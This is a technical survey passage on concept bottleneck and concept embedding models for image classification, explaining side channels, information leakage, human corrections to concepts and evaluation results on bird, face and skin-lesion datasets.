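### Fitting the residual afterwards

The hybrid post-hoc CBM, or PCBM-h, starts from a network that someone has already trained. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build it in four steps:

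1. Take the network's embedding f(x), the list of values just before its final layer.
2. For each concept, collect 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and fit a linear boundary between their embeddings. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, c_i, represents the concept, and its value for an image is ⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ‖c_i‖².
3. Train a sparse linear predictor g from these concept values to the labels, and then freeze it.
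4. Train a second linear predictor r, which takes the whole embedding, to reduce the error that remains when its output is added to that of g. This is the residual predictor, and its output is the side channel.

The final score for each class is g(concept values) + r(f(x)). Removing r restores the original concept-only model, because the last stage of training doesn't change it.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and COCO-Stuff), on birds and on two sets of skin-lesion images.

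| Dataset | Measure | Concepts only | With residual | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 77.7% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 52.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| COCO-Stuff | mean average precision | 74.1% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| CUB | accuracy | 58.8% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| HAM10000 (skin) | ROC-AUC | 94.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| ISIC (skin) | ROC-AUC | 73.6% | 80.1% | 82.1% |

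The residual helped most on CIFAR-100, where the model had to separate 100 classes using 170 general visual concepts. It helped less when Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a better list of 527 concepts from a public knowledge graph, raising accuracy from 60.0% to 69.1%. The gain on ISIC is uncertain because the standard error with the residual was 5.6 points.

PCBM-h ends up so close to the original network because g and r are both linear functions of the same embedding, so their sum is too. If training placed no limit on r, the best sum would be the best linear classifier on the embedding, whatever the concepts were, because r could cancel any unhelpful part of g. In practice, a penalty on large weights and a short training run limit r. Still, high accuracy with the residual is not evidence that the concepts contribute much to the predictions.

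Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that, on the two CIFAR datasets, PCBM-h mostly agreed with the concept-only model when that model was confident, and that the residual changed predictions only to fix mistakes. They also warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Marcou and colleagues describe a 2024 successor, the incremental residual CBM, which is designed to match the residual's directions to additional named concepts.

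### Hard concepts with a binary side channel

The hard CBM that Havasi and colleagues used to estimate completeness is also a way to recover the missing information without leakage. Its side channel z has 20 yes-or-no variables for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. Training maximises

log p(c|x) + log E_{z∼p(z|x)}[p(y|c,z)]

The first term rewards correct concepts, and the second rewards a correct label, averaged over values of z drawn from the side-channel encoder. The second term uses the true concept vector c, so the label error can't train the model to encode extra information in the concept values.

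Gradients can't pass through a random yes-or-no draw, so Havasi and colleagues use the REINFORCE estimator, which samples several settings of z and makes the ones that led to the correct label more probable. To predict, the model samples 200 combinations of c and z and averages the resulting label probabilities.

They also changed the concept encoder. A standard encoder predicts each concept separately, which is a problem when concepts exclude each other. If it gives "red wing" and "black wing" a probability of 50% each, sampling them separately produces both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. An autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts before it, so sampling "red wing" first makes "black wing" very unlikely.

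With all 112 bird concepts, the chain raised the share of photographs with every concept correct from 68.0% to 81.4%, and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. On the hospital task, it raised label accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5%. Neither model had a side channel, so these gains come from the chain alone.

Havasi and colleagues tested the side channel separately, on models trained with only some of the concepts. Adding it raised the hard CBM's accuracy to the level of a jointly trained soft CBM. When they switched it off, accuracy fell back to that of the hard CBM without a side channel.

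The chain complicates interventions, because a correction should also affect the concepts before it. Havasi and colleagues handle this by weighting the samples. If a user enters "black wing", a sample that already contains "red wing" gets almost no weight, because the chain assigns the combination a low probability.

The method is also slow. On the hospital data, one pass through the training set took 27 seconds for the hard CBM, 173 with the chain and 309 with the chain and the side channel. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes a 2024 method by Vandenhirtz and colleagues that replaces the chain with a single joint distribution over the concepts.

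### Training order and corrections

In a hybrid CBM, the label error updates the named concepts, the free neurons and the label predictor together. The loss does not reward the label predictor for getting "large" from its concept neuron instead of a free one. With 1,680 free neurons, the model can pass the same information to the label predictor in many ways without using the concept neuron.

Sawada and Nakamura showed that accuracy can depend very little on the named concepts. They removed named concepts at random and added the same number of unsupervised ones, keeping the total at 112. A standard CBM's accuracy dropped sharply as it lost named concepts, while CBM-AUC's barely changed. The unsupervised concepts didn't simply relearn the missing ones, because no single unit correlated strongly with them.

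In PCBM-h the concept weights are frozen before the residual is trained, so the residual fits only what the concept-only model missed. It may have less to add than the missing concepts suggest, because soft concept values carry extra information even when the concepts are trained without the label. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They trained an encoder to recognise fours and fives on data containing neither, then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

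Yuksekgonul and colleagues also measured how well PCBM-h responds to corrections of the whole model. In each of ten tests, one class appeared with a particular concept during training but not in testing. For example, every training photograph of a table included a dog, but the test photographs showed tables without dogs. They deleted the weight from "dog" to "table" and rescaled the remaining weights. Accuracy on the affected class rose by 9.3 points without the residual and by 5.8 with it. The gain was probably smaller with the residual because the embedding still contained information about the dog. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, using models built on concept names, the gains were nearly equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points.

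The residual also made little difference to how much correcting single concepts helped. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added a residual to post-hoc CBMs that already responded poorly to interventions. Accuracy improved slightly, and the intervention curves were about as steep as before. This fits the design, because r doesn't depend on the concept values, so a correction changes the class scores by the same amount with or without the residual.

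Havasi and colleagues trained the side channel and label predictor together, but interventions still worked. Models trained on part of the concept list responded to corrections as well as a model trained on all of it, except on birds when they had only one or two concept groups. Interventions probably worked because the label predictor learned from true concept values, which were more reliable than z where the two carried the same information, since the side channel had to infer z from the photograph. Interventions had little effect in later tests of jointly trained hybrids, which lack this advantage.

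### How corrections stop mattering

Suppose a linear label predictor decides between raven and crow with the score 2 × large + 10 × z − 6, where a positive score means raven and z is a side channel that has come to track size. One photograph of a raven gives no sense of scale, so the encoder outputs 0.2 for "large" and 0.1 for z. The score is 0.4 + 1 − 6 = −4.6, and the model predicts crow. When a birdwatcher corrects "large" to 1, the score rises only to −3, and the prediction is still crow. The encoder computes the concept and the side channel from the same photograph, so they will often be wrong together, and the birdwatcher can correct only the concept.

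*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* gives the extreme case, in which a single side-channel neuron encodes the label itself. One neuron is enough even for 200 species. If the species are numbered from 1 to 200 and the neuron outputs the species number z, the model can give species k the score 2kz − k², which is highest for the species whose number is closest to z. This score is linear in z, so a linear layer can compute it with every concept weight set to zero.

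Such a model could predict every concept correctly and have weights that are easy to read, so neither high concept accuracy nor a simple label predictor guarantees that corrections will work. Koh and colleagues suggested restricting the side channel, or training it against an adversary, so that it doesn't duplicate the named concepts. Later training methods address this problem.

### A side channel for a complete concept set

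A side channel can raise accuracy even when no information is missing. Take the XOR label again, which is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, is present. For a linear predictor's score w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b to be positive only when the label is "yes", it would need

- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, for the two "yes" cases;
- b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, for the two "no" cases.

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which is a contradiction. Two extra neurons solve the problem if one carries "c₁ and not c₂" and the other "c₂ and not c₁":

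| c₁ | c₂ | z₁ = c₁ and not c₂ | z₂ = c₂ and not c₁ | Score z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |

The score uses neither c₁ nor c₂ directly. If the encoder misses c₁ and a user corrects it, z₁ and z₂ keep the values computed from the image, so the answer doesn't change.

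The variable weights in CBM-AUC can do the same job without any unsupervised concepts. With weights θ₁ = 1 − c₂ and θ₂ = 1 − c₁, the sum θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ is 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. But if both concepts are present and the network misses c₁, it computes θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, so the output is 1 instead of 0. Correcting c₁ doesn't change the output, because its weight is still 0.

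A label predictor with a hidden layer could compute XOR from the concepts alone and would respond to the correction, but its weights would be much harder to read. A linear predictor has readable weights, though the largest ones may belong to the side channel.

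## How concept embedding models work

The concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores extra information in the representation of each concept. The network computes two vectors per concept from each input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and gives the label predictor a mixture of the two. Correcting a concept changes this mixture, whereas a hybrid CBM stores its extra information in neurons that belong to no concept, so a correction leaves them unchanged.

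### One photograph, step by step

Suppose the concepts are black wings, black beak and large, and the input is a photograph of a raven against an empty sky, with nothing to show its size. The model gets from the photograph to a species in six steps:

1. A deep network ψ reduces the photograph x to a short list of numbers, the hidden code h = ψ(x), which all concepts share.
2. Two one-layer maps per concept turn h into vectors of m numbers each: c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺) for "present" and c⁻ = a(W⁻h + b⁻) for "absent". W⁺, W⁻, b⁺ and b⁻ are learned, and a is the leaky ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones.
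3. A scoring function computes the probability that the concept is present from both vectors: p = σ(W_s[c⁺, c⁻] + b_s), where σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. Every concept uses the same W_s and b_s.
4. The model mixes the two vectors: ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.
5. It joins the mixtures for all k concepts end to end, which gives a bottleneck of k × m units.
6. A linear label predictor f computes a score for each species from these units.

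As an example of steps 3 and 4, suppose m = 2 and the vectors for "large" are (1.0, 0.2) for present and (−0.4, 0.8) for absent. If the scoring function has weights 1, −1, 1 and −2 and a constant of −1, the total is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 1.6 − 1 = −2.2, so p = σ(−2.2) = 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (1.0, 0.2) + 0.9 × (−0.4, 0.8) = (−0.26, 0.74), which is close to the absent vector.

The bird model has 112 concepts and m = 16, so its bottleneck has 1,792 units instead of the 112 in a standard CBM. A linear predictor for 200 species then has 358,400 weights, compared with 22,400. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used single layers in step 2 to limit the number of parameters. The concepts share one scoring function, so it needs 33 parameters in total instead of 33 per concept.

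A user reads the probabilities p as the explanation of the prediction, as in a standard CBM. The label predictor is still linear, but its weights are harder to use because each one now applies to one of 16 unnamed numbers. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a vector for "yellow" that begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, none of which means anything on its own.

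### The training loss

A CEM trains with a CBM's joint loss, with the weight of the concept error written α:

L = average over examples of [ L_task(y, f(ĉ₁, …, ĉ_k)) + α · L_concept(c, p) ]

Both errors are cross-entropies, or negative log-probabilities of the correct values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used α = 5 for birds and α = 1 for faces, and in both cases adjusted the concept error to compensate for the imbalance between present and absent labels.

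Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the vectors as supervised, unlike the free neurons of a hybrid CBM, but the supervision is partial. The concept error depends on the vectors only through p, which is computed from one weighted sum of the 32 numbers in a concept's two vectors. The vectors can change without affecting the concept error as long as this sum stays the same, so training to reduce the label error can make them store any other information that helps identify the species.

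### Why a correction swaps vectors

In a standard CBM, a birdwatcher who knows that the raven is large overwrites 0.1 with 1. A CEM represents "large" with 16 numbers, which no birdwatcher could supply correctly, so the birdwatcher sets the probability p to 1 instead. The mixture then becomes the present vector, which the network has already computed. In the example, the mixture changes from (−0.26, 0.74) to (1.0, 0.2). Setting p to 0 would give (−0.4, 0.8).

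A standard CBM follows the same rule with fixed vectors of length one. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write both cases as a single formula:

ĉ = q · c⁺ + (1 − q) · c⁻, with q = μ · c + (1 − μ) · p

Here μ is 1 if the user corrects the concept and 0 if not, and c is the value the user enters. With c⁺ = [1] and c⁻ = [0], the mixture equals q, so the formula describes a CBM. With a CEM, the experimenter also doesn't have to choose a number to stand for "true", as they do with CBMs that use logits.

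The effect of a correction on the species scores shows how far a CEM departs from a CBM. If w_i is the list of weights that one species gives to concept i, its score is

Σ_i p_i · [w_i · (c_i⁺ − c_i⁻)] + Σ_i w_i · c_i⁻ + constant

The first sum looks like a CBM's score, with each concept probability multiplied by a weight. The weight, in square brackets, depends on the photograph because the two vectors do. Suppose "raven" gives "large" the weights (2, −1). For the photograph above, the bracketed weight is 2 × 1.4 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 3.4, so raising p from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.06 to the raven score. For another photograph with present vector (0.3, 0.6) and absent vector (−0.1, 0.7), the bracketed weight is 2 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.9, and the same correction adds only 0.81.

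The second sum contains no concept probabilities, so it acts like the residual predictor in PCBM-h. A CEM with a linear label predictor therefore combines the two kinds of side channel described earlier, weights that vary by image and an added residual, although its architecture has no separate component for either.

### The side channel inside each concept

Both vectors are computed from h, which is computed from the photograph, so replacing one vector with the other doesn't remove the photograph's influence. Suppose "large" is missing from the concept list. Training can make the present vector for "black beak" equal (1.0, 0.2) on ravens and (0.7, 0.5) on crows. Both values represent "black beak", but the label predictor can use the difference between them to infer the bird's size. A birdwatcher who confirms that the beak is black selects the present vector, which still contains the size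 information.

This helps when the concept list is incomplete, because corrections keep the information that makes up for the missing concept. But a user can't override that information if it is wrong. If the network misjudged the raven's size and the beak vector is (0.7, 0.5), confirming that the beak is black makes that misleading vector the whole representation of the beak. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, say that CEMs respond poorly to corrections on inputs unlike the training data because the representation still depends on the input.

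Nothing in the architecture restricts a concept's vectors to details of that concept, and they have room for far more. In the bird model, h has only 16 numbers, the same as each vector. The one-layer map from h to a vector loses no information if its weight matrix is invertible, as almost all square matrices are, because leaky ReLU is also invertible. The present vector for "black beak" would then be enough to recover all of h, including everything the network extracted about the tail, the background and the bird's size.

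For this reason, *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* treats the probabilities as the concepts c and the two vectors per concept as the side channel z. In the bird model, z has 112 × 2 × 16 = 3,584 numbers. The concept values decide how much of each vector reaches the label predictor, whereas the free neurons of a hybrid CBM reach it directly. Once a user has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives exactly one of the two vectors for each concept, which is half of z.

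Kůr and colleagues use "concept embedding model" more broadly, for any model whose internal representation divides into one part per concept. This includes even a CBM that passes logits to its label predictor.

### RandInt

Without random intervention (RandInt), the label predictor would train only on mixtures, and would receive a nearly pure present or absent vector only when p was close to 1 or 0. RandInt also trains it on corrected concepts by independently replacing each concept's p with the true value c with probability 0.25 for each training image. At test time, the model always uses p unless a user intervenes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose 0.25 because the benefit for corrections levelled off around that value, while higher values slightly reduced accuracy when no concepts were corrected.

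RandInt also changes which vector learns from the label error. Training adjusts each vector in proportion to its share of the mixture, so the present vector receives a fraction p of the label error's gradient (the signal that says which way to change) and the absent vector receives 1 − p. In the raven example, p is 0.1 although the bird is large:

| | Present vector's share | Absent vector's share |
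|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training step, p = 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| RandInt step, p replaced by 1 | 100% | 0% |

In the ordinary step, the label predictor's feedback about a large bird mostly trains the vector for birds that are not large, whereas RandInt sends all of it to the correct vector. The concept error adjusts both vectors in either case, because the scoring function uses both. If the network had already predicted p = 0.97, RandInt would barely change how the label predictor's feedback is divided between the vectors, so this effect matters most for concepts that the model gets wrong or is unsure about.

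In an ordinary training step, the label error can also push p up or down, since a different mixture might suit the species better. Leakage arises this way in a jointly trained CBM. When RandInt replaces p with a constant, the label error can no longer change p through the mixture.

RandInt has a different effect in a standard CBM, where a concept's value is its whole representation. Replacing that value stops the label error from training the encoder through that concept, so the CBM approaches independent training as the replacement probability approaches 1. A CEM doesn't, because the label error still trains the correct vector however often RandInt intervenes.

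Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt to dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training so that a network can't depend on any one of them. With 112 concepts, there are 2¹¹² possible patterns of corrections, but at a probability of 0.25 RandInt corrects 28 concepts per training image on average and almost always between 14 and 42. The model practically never trains on an image with all its concepts corrected, so its behaviour in that case is an extrapolation. Later methods such as IntCEM, from *Learning to Receive Help*, keep the CEM representation and change the training to prepare the model for longer sequences of corrections.

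### Vectors that do not depend on the image

Several variants remove the image from a corrected concept by replacing its vector with one that is the same for every input.

The probabilistic concept bottleneck model, or ProbCBM, comes from Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They wanted a model that could express doubt when, for example, a bird's tail is out of sight. For each concept the network outputs a normal distribution over vectors, with a mean and a spread, instead of one vector. Each concept also has two learned anchor points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent", which all images share. The model draws a vector z from the distribution and computes the concept's probability from its distances to the anchors:

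p = σ(a · (‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

where a is a learned positive number. With anchors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the vector (0.2, 0.6) is at distance 1.0 from "present" and 1.34 from "absent". If a = 5, the probability is σ(5 × 0.34) ≈ 0.85. A wide distribution indicates an uncertain concept, and the model measures the uncertainty as the geometric mean of the spreads. Kim and colleagues used this to choose which bird concepts to correct first, and accuracy rose faster than when they corrected concepts in random order.

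A correction in ProbCBM replaces the sampled vector with the anchor. While training the label predictor, Kim and colleagues randomly substitute the correct anchor for the predicted vector, much as RandInt does. They train the concept part first and the label predictor afterwards, so the label error can't put species information into the vectors. ProbCBM got 71.8% of bird species right, compared with 70.8% for a CBM and 75.9% for a CEM. Kim and colleagues attribute the CEM's higher accuracy to its joint training.

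V-CEM, a variational version of the CEM by De Santis and colleagues, keeps joint training and image-specific vectors but draws the vectors towards fixed centres. Each concept has a learned mean vector μ⁺ for "present" and μ⁻ for "absent". Training minimises

L = (1/k) · L_concept + λ_t · L_task + λ_p · L_prior

where L_prior penalises distance between an image's vector and the centre for its concept value. If the spread is 1, the penalty is half the squared distance. De Santis and colleagues set λ_t = 0.1 and λ_p = 0.05. With λ_p = 0 the model behaves like a CEM, and as λ_p grows it approaches a CBM because every image with the concept gets nearly the same vector. A correction substitutes μ⁺ or μ⁻ for the image's own vector. On five image and text tasks without corrections, V-CEM matched or beat the CEM on four and fell half a point short on the other. MixCEM, from *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*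 (2025), is another CEM variant for corrections on unfamiliar inputs.

When the concept list is incomplete, correcting a concept by replacing its vector with a fixed one can remove information about the species that the original vector carried. For example, if "large" is missing from the list, a crow and a raven give the label predictor the same input once a user has corrected every concept in ProbCBM or V-CEM.

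*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that also gives each concept one present and one absent vector, shared by all images, but predicts by search instead of in a single pass. Three networks each output an energy, a number that is lower when two things fit together better. One compares the image with a species, another compares the image with the concepts, and the third compares the concepts with a species. To classify a photograph, the model searches for the combination of species and concept values with the lowest weighted sum of energies. If a user corrects "yellow breast", the model holds that value constant and the search adjusts related concepts such as "yellow belly", which a CEM leaves unchanged.

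The concept vectors in this model contain no image information, but the network that compares the image directly with each species is a side channel. It uses no concepts, so correcting a concept doesn't change its energies. *EQ-CBM* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) also uses energy-based models. It uses them to encode concepts as probabilities and combines them with quantized vectors, which take their values from a limited set.

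### Reading a rule from the vectors

In the Deep Concept Reasoner, by Barbiero and colleagues, small networks use the concept vectors to construct a logical rule for each class. The model then applies the rule to the concept probabilities instead of computing a score from the vectors. For every concept and class, one network outputs the concept's relevance to the rule, and another outputs its role, which is 1 if the concept should be present and 0 if it should be absent.

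Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a banana, with the concepts soft, round and yellow. Suppose the relevance values are 0, 1 and 1 and the roles are 0, 0 and 1. The rule is then "not round and yellow", which ignores softness. If the probabilities are 0.9 for soft, 0.1 for round and 0.8 for yellow, "not round" is true to degree 0.9 and "yellow" to degree 0.8. Their fuzzy logic takes the minimum for "and", so the score for banana is 0.8. All the steps are differentiable, so the model can learn its rules from labelled examples.

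This model beat decision trees and logistic regression trained on concept values by up to about 25% in ROC-AUC, with the largest gains where the vectors contained information that the values lacked. In adding two handwritten digits, it reached 97.4% accuracy without being given the rules of addition, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for systems that were given them.

The rule is easy to read, but the model chooses it based on the image. Suppose the concepts are only black wings and black beak. For a raven photograph, the model can write "raven if black wings and black beak", which evaluates to true. For a crow photograph, it can write "raven if not black wings", which evaluates to false. Both rules use correct concept values, but the model chose between them using the bird's size, which neither rule mentions. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*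 therefore classifies the rule itself as the side channel. Barbiero and colleagues join the rules from all training images with "or" to get one formula per class, but acknowledge that it may not match the model's behaviour exactly.

*CLMN* (2025) applies the same pair of networks to language models. According to the paper, a classifier using only the rules would perform badly because it doesn't fully use the information in the feature vectors.

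### More than two vectors per concept

The most recent variants give the vectors more internal structure. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) build a concept's present vector from the vectors of its sub-concepts. In their kitchen images, "contains vegetables" might have the sub-concepts "contains onions" and "contains carrots". The network computes a preliminary present vector, derives a vector for each sub-concept from it, and sums these vectors, weighted by the sub-concepts' probabilities. The absent vector has its own sub-concepts, which can occur only when the main concept is missing.

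The probability of the main concept also comes from its sub-concepts:

p = ½ · (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

where p⁺ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts of "present" and p⁻ the highest among those of "absent". If onions have a probability of 0.9 and the likeliest sub-concept of "absent" has 0.2, the probability of vegetables is 0.85. A user can correct either level. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, extend the design to trees of any depth, so that "apple" can contain "red apple". If a user confirms a sub-concept of "present", the model can mark its parent as present too. This turns some of the unnamed content of a CEM's vectors into separate values that a user can change, provided that each sub-concept has a meaning people can recognise.

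Other extensions handle concepts that are not yes-or-no. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) defines the embedding layer with an adjustable number of states per concept. Wing colour could then be one concept with a vector for each colour, instead of the separate yes-or-no concepts used in the bird models above. For concepts with continuous values, *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) multiplies the concept's vector by its predicted value. If the vector is (1.0, 0.2) and a user corrects the value from 2 to 3, the label predictor receives (3.0, 0.6) instead of (2.0, 0.4). The original vector still comes from the image, so the correction changes the length of the scaled vector but not its direction.

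## What tests of concept embedding models found

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the original CEM in 2022 on three artificial tasks and on the CUB bird and CelebA face datasets. They compared it with a hard CBM, a soft CBM, a hybrid CBM and an ordinary network. All five models shared the same architecture. The hybrid CBM and the ordinary network had as many bottleneck units as the CEM, so a smaller bottleneck could not explain a worse result from either. Every label predictor was a single linear layer, and each result is the average of five runs with different random seeds.

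### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

The artificial tasks were small enough to work out by hand what the concepts allow:

- **XOR.** The input is two random numbers between 0 and 1. The concepts are whether each exceeds a half, and the label is "yes" if exactly one does.
- **Trigonometry.** The input is seven features computed from three random numbers. The concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero.
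- **Dot.** The model receives the sum and the difference of two random arrows in a plane. Each concept is whether an arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow. The label is whether the two random arrows are less than 90 degrees apart.

| Task accuracy | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
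| Trigonometry | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Dot | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| CUB | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 26.8% |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 45 points over standard CBMs on Dot and 5 points over the ordinary network on CelebA, but the gains calculated from their accuracy figures are 49 and 4 points.

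Much of the CEM's lead on Dot, where the concept set is incomplete, comes from the linear label predictor. If both arrows fall on the same side of the plane, they are less than 90 degrees apart three times out of four, so perfect concept values allow 75% accuracy. Reaching that accuracy requires checking whether the two arrows are on the same side, which is the XOR problem again. A linear predictor can't solve it, so the standard CBMs scored at chance. With a hidden layer in the label predictor, they might have reached about 75%, which would have reduced the CEM's lead to about 22 points.

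In Trigonometry, the concepts alone also allow at most 75% accuracy, because the signs determine the label only when the two numbers have the same sign. The soft CBM reached 98.4% because its concept scores leaked the size of each number. The CEM did no better, despite its extra vectors.

The CUB gain is harder to explain by missing information, since the 112 concepts determine the species. It appeared again in the 2025 tests in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, where a CEM got 76.7% on CUB and an ordinary network got 71.2%. Hybrids and CEMs were close on CelebA in both years, with the hybrid ahead in 2025 (35.4% against 34.9%).

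Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the CEM's advantage over standard CBMs grew as they removed concept labels. With labels for only some of the CUB concepts, hybrids and CEMs lost little accuracy, while hard and soft CBMs lost a lot. Using vectors made each training pass through the images less than 10% longer, and accuracy levelled off at 8 to 16 numbers per vector.

### Right and wrong corrections

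Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then corrected randomly chosen concepts on CUB and CelebA. The CEM's accuracy climbed steadily. The hybrid's accuracy started high but barely changed, and after several corrections even the standard CBMs overtook it. Training the hybrid with RandInt didn't close the gap. The CEM responded much less to corrections when trained without RandInt. In standard CBMs, RandInt helped slightly on CUB but did harm on CelebA.

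On CUB, independently trained soft CBMs tended to gain more accuracy than the CEM when given correct concept values. On CelebA, where the concept list is incomplete, they gained only a little, and the CEM ended up far more accurate.

The 2025 tests complicate the verdict on hybrids. The table gives accuracy before any correction and after correcting every concept.

| Dataset | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
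|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 71.0% → 98.0% | 73.7% → 98.1% | 76.7% → 98.8% |
| CUB, incomplete | 56.5% → 79.6% | 72.1% → 87.5% | 74.4% → 92.1% |
| CelebA | 24.2% → 40.2% | 35.4% → 36.4% | 34.9% → 54.8% |

On CelebA the hybrid gained one point from corrections and the CEM gained twenty, which matches the 2022 finding. On the full CUB list the hybrid ended less than a point behind the CEM. The CUB result may differ because the 2025 experiments chose each model's settings by its whole intervention curve, which favours versions that respond to corrections. Hybrids can ignore corrections, but they may not always do so.

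On CelebA, the CEM's image information gave it no net advantage once a user had corrected every concept. A classifier given only the six true concept values, without the image, got the same accuracy as the CEM, 54.8%. This is well above one in four because the two withheld attributes are partly predictable from the other six.

People can make mistakes when correcting concepts, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with deliberately wrong values. Accuracy fell quickly in the hard and soft CBMs, fell only after a few errors in the CEM, and hardly changed in the hybrid. The researchers suggest that the CEM's "wrong" vector still carries useful information about the task because the network computes both vectors from the same photograph. But the model can't distinguish a mistaken correction from a valid one, so whatever reduces the harm from mistaken corrections can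 also reduce the benefit of valid ones.

### What the Concept Alignment Score measures

Concept accuracy applies to a single score per concept. To judge a vector, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the Concept Alignment Score (CAS), which checks whether images with similar vectors for a concept also have the same label for it:

1. For one concept, group the test images into clusters by their representations of that concept.
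2. Compute the homogeneity of the clusters, 1 − H(C|Π)/H(C), where C is the true concept label and Π is the cluster an image belongs to. Homogeneity is 1 if no cluster mixes images with and without the concept.
3. Repeat for different numbers of clusters, from 2 upwards in steps of 50, and average.
4. Average over all concepts.

Suppose half of 100 bird photographs show white wings. The clustering produces two groups of 50, one with 45 white-winged birds and the other with 5. Before clustering, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a bird's wings are white. Knowing the bird's group reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the homogeneity is 0.53.

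On CUB, the CEM scored highest at 86.1%, followed by the hybrid at 83.2% and the hard and soft CBMs at about 81%. On Dot, the CEM scored 96.0% and the hybrid 72.7%.

There are several reasons not to lean on these numbers:

- An ordinary network that never saw a concept label scored 82.1% on CUB, above both standard CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues put this down to concepts that occur only in particular species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by concept.
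- The score has no natural zero. With as many clusters as images, every cluster is trivially pure.
- For a hybrid, they defined the representation of each concept as its own neuron plus all the unsupervised ones. On CUB that is one supervised number among 1,681, so the supervised number has little influence on which images count as similar. The definition itself puts the hybrid at a disadvantage.

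Most importantly, CAS can't detect leakage. A vector that encodes both white wings and the species would score very well. Plots of the CEM's vectors suggest something like this. The images split into two clear groups, with and without white wings, and within each group birds of the same species sit close together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took this as a sign of rich concept meaning, but it could equally mean that the "white wings" vector encodes a lot of information about things other than wings. The Sidechannel Independence Score addresses the separate question of how far the label predictor relies on that extra information.

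### Information flow and the transfer test

The information-plane analysis tracks how much information the bottleneck carries about the input, I(X;Ĉ), and about the label, I(Ĉ;Y), during training. I(X;Ĉ) rose throughout training in CEMs and hybrids, but tended to fall in hard and soft CBMs and in the ordinary network. This fits the idea that representing each concept as a single number discards details the task needs.

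The method shows that more information gets through, but not whether that information concerns the beak, the species or the background. The estimates also depend on an arbitrary choice of noise. The result is infinite or undefined for a deterministic network with continuous activations, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added artificial noise with a variance proportional to the number of bottleneck units. A CEM with 1,792 units and a CBM with 112 therefore get different amounts of noise, so comparing the shapes of their curves is safer than comparing their heights.

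In a transfer test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a hybrid and a CEM on CUB with a random 28 of the 112 concepts. Both models identified the species correctly about 77% of the time. The researchers then fitted simple logistic classifiers to predict each of the other 84 concepts from the whole bottleneck. The classifiers were right 94.3% of the time with the CEM's bottleneck and 91.8% with the hybrid's.

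On CUB, answering "absent" for every concept would score around 90%. Compared with that baseline, the CEM's bottleneck made roughly two-fifths fewer errors and the hybrid's about a fifth fewer. The difference between the two is real, but the raw percentages make both look better than they are.

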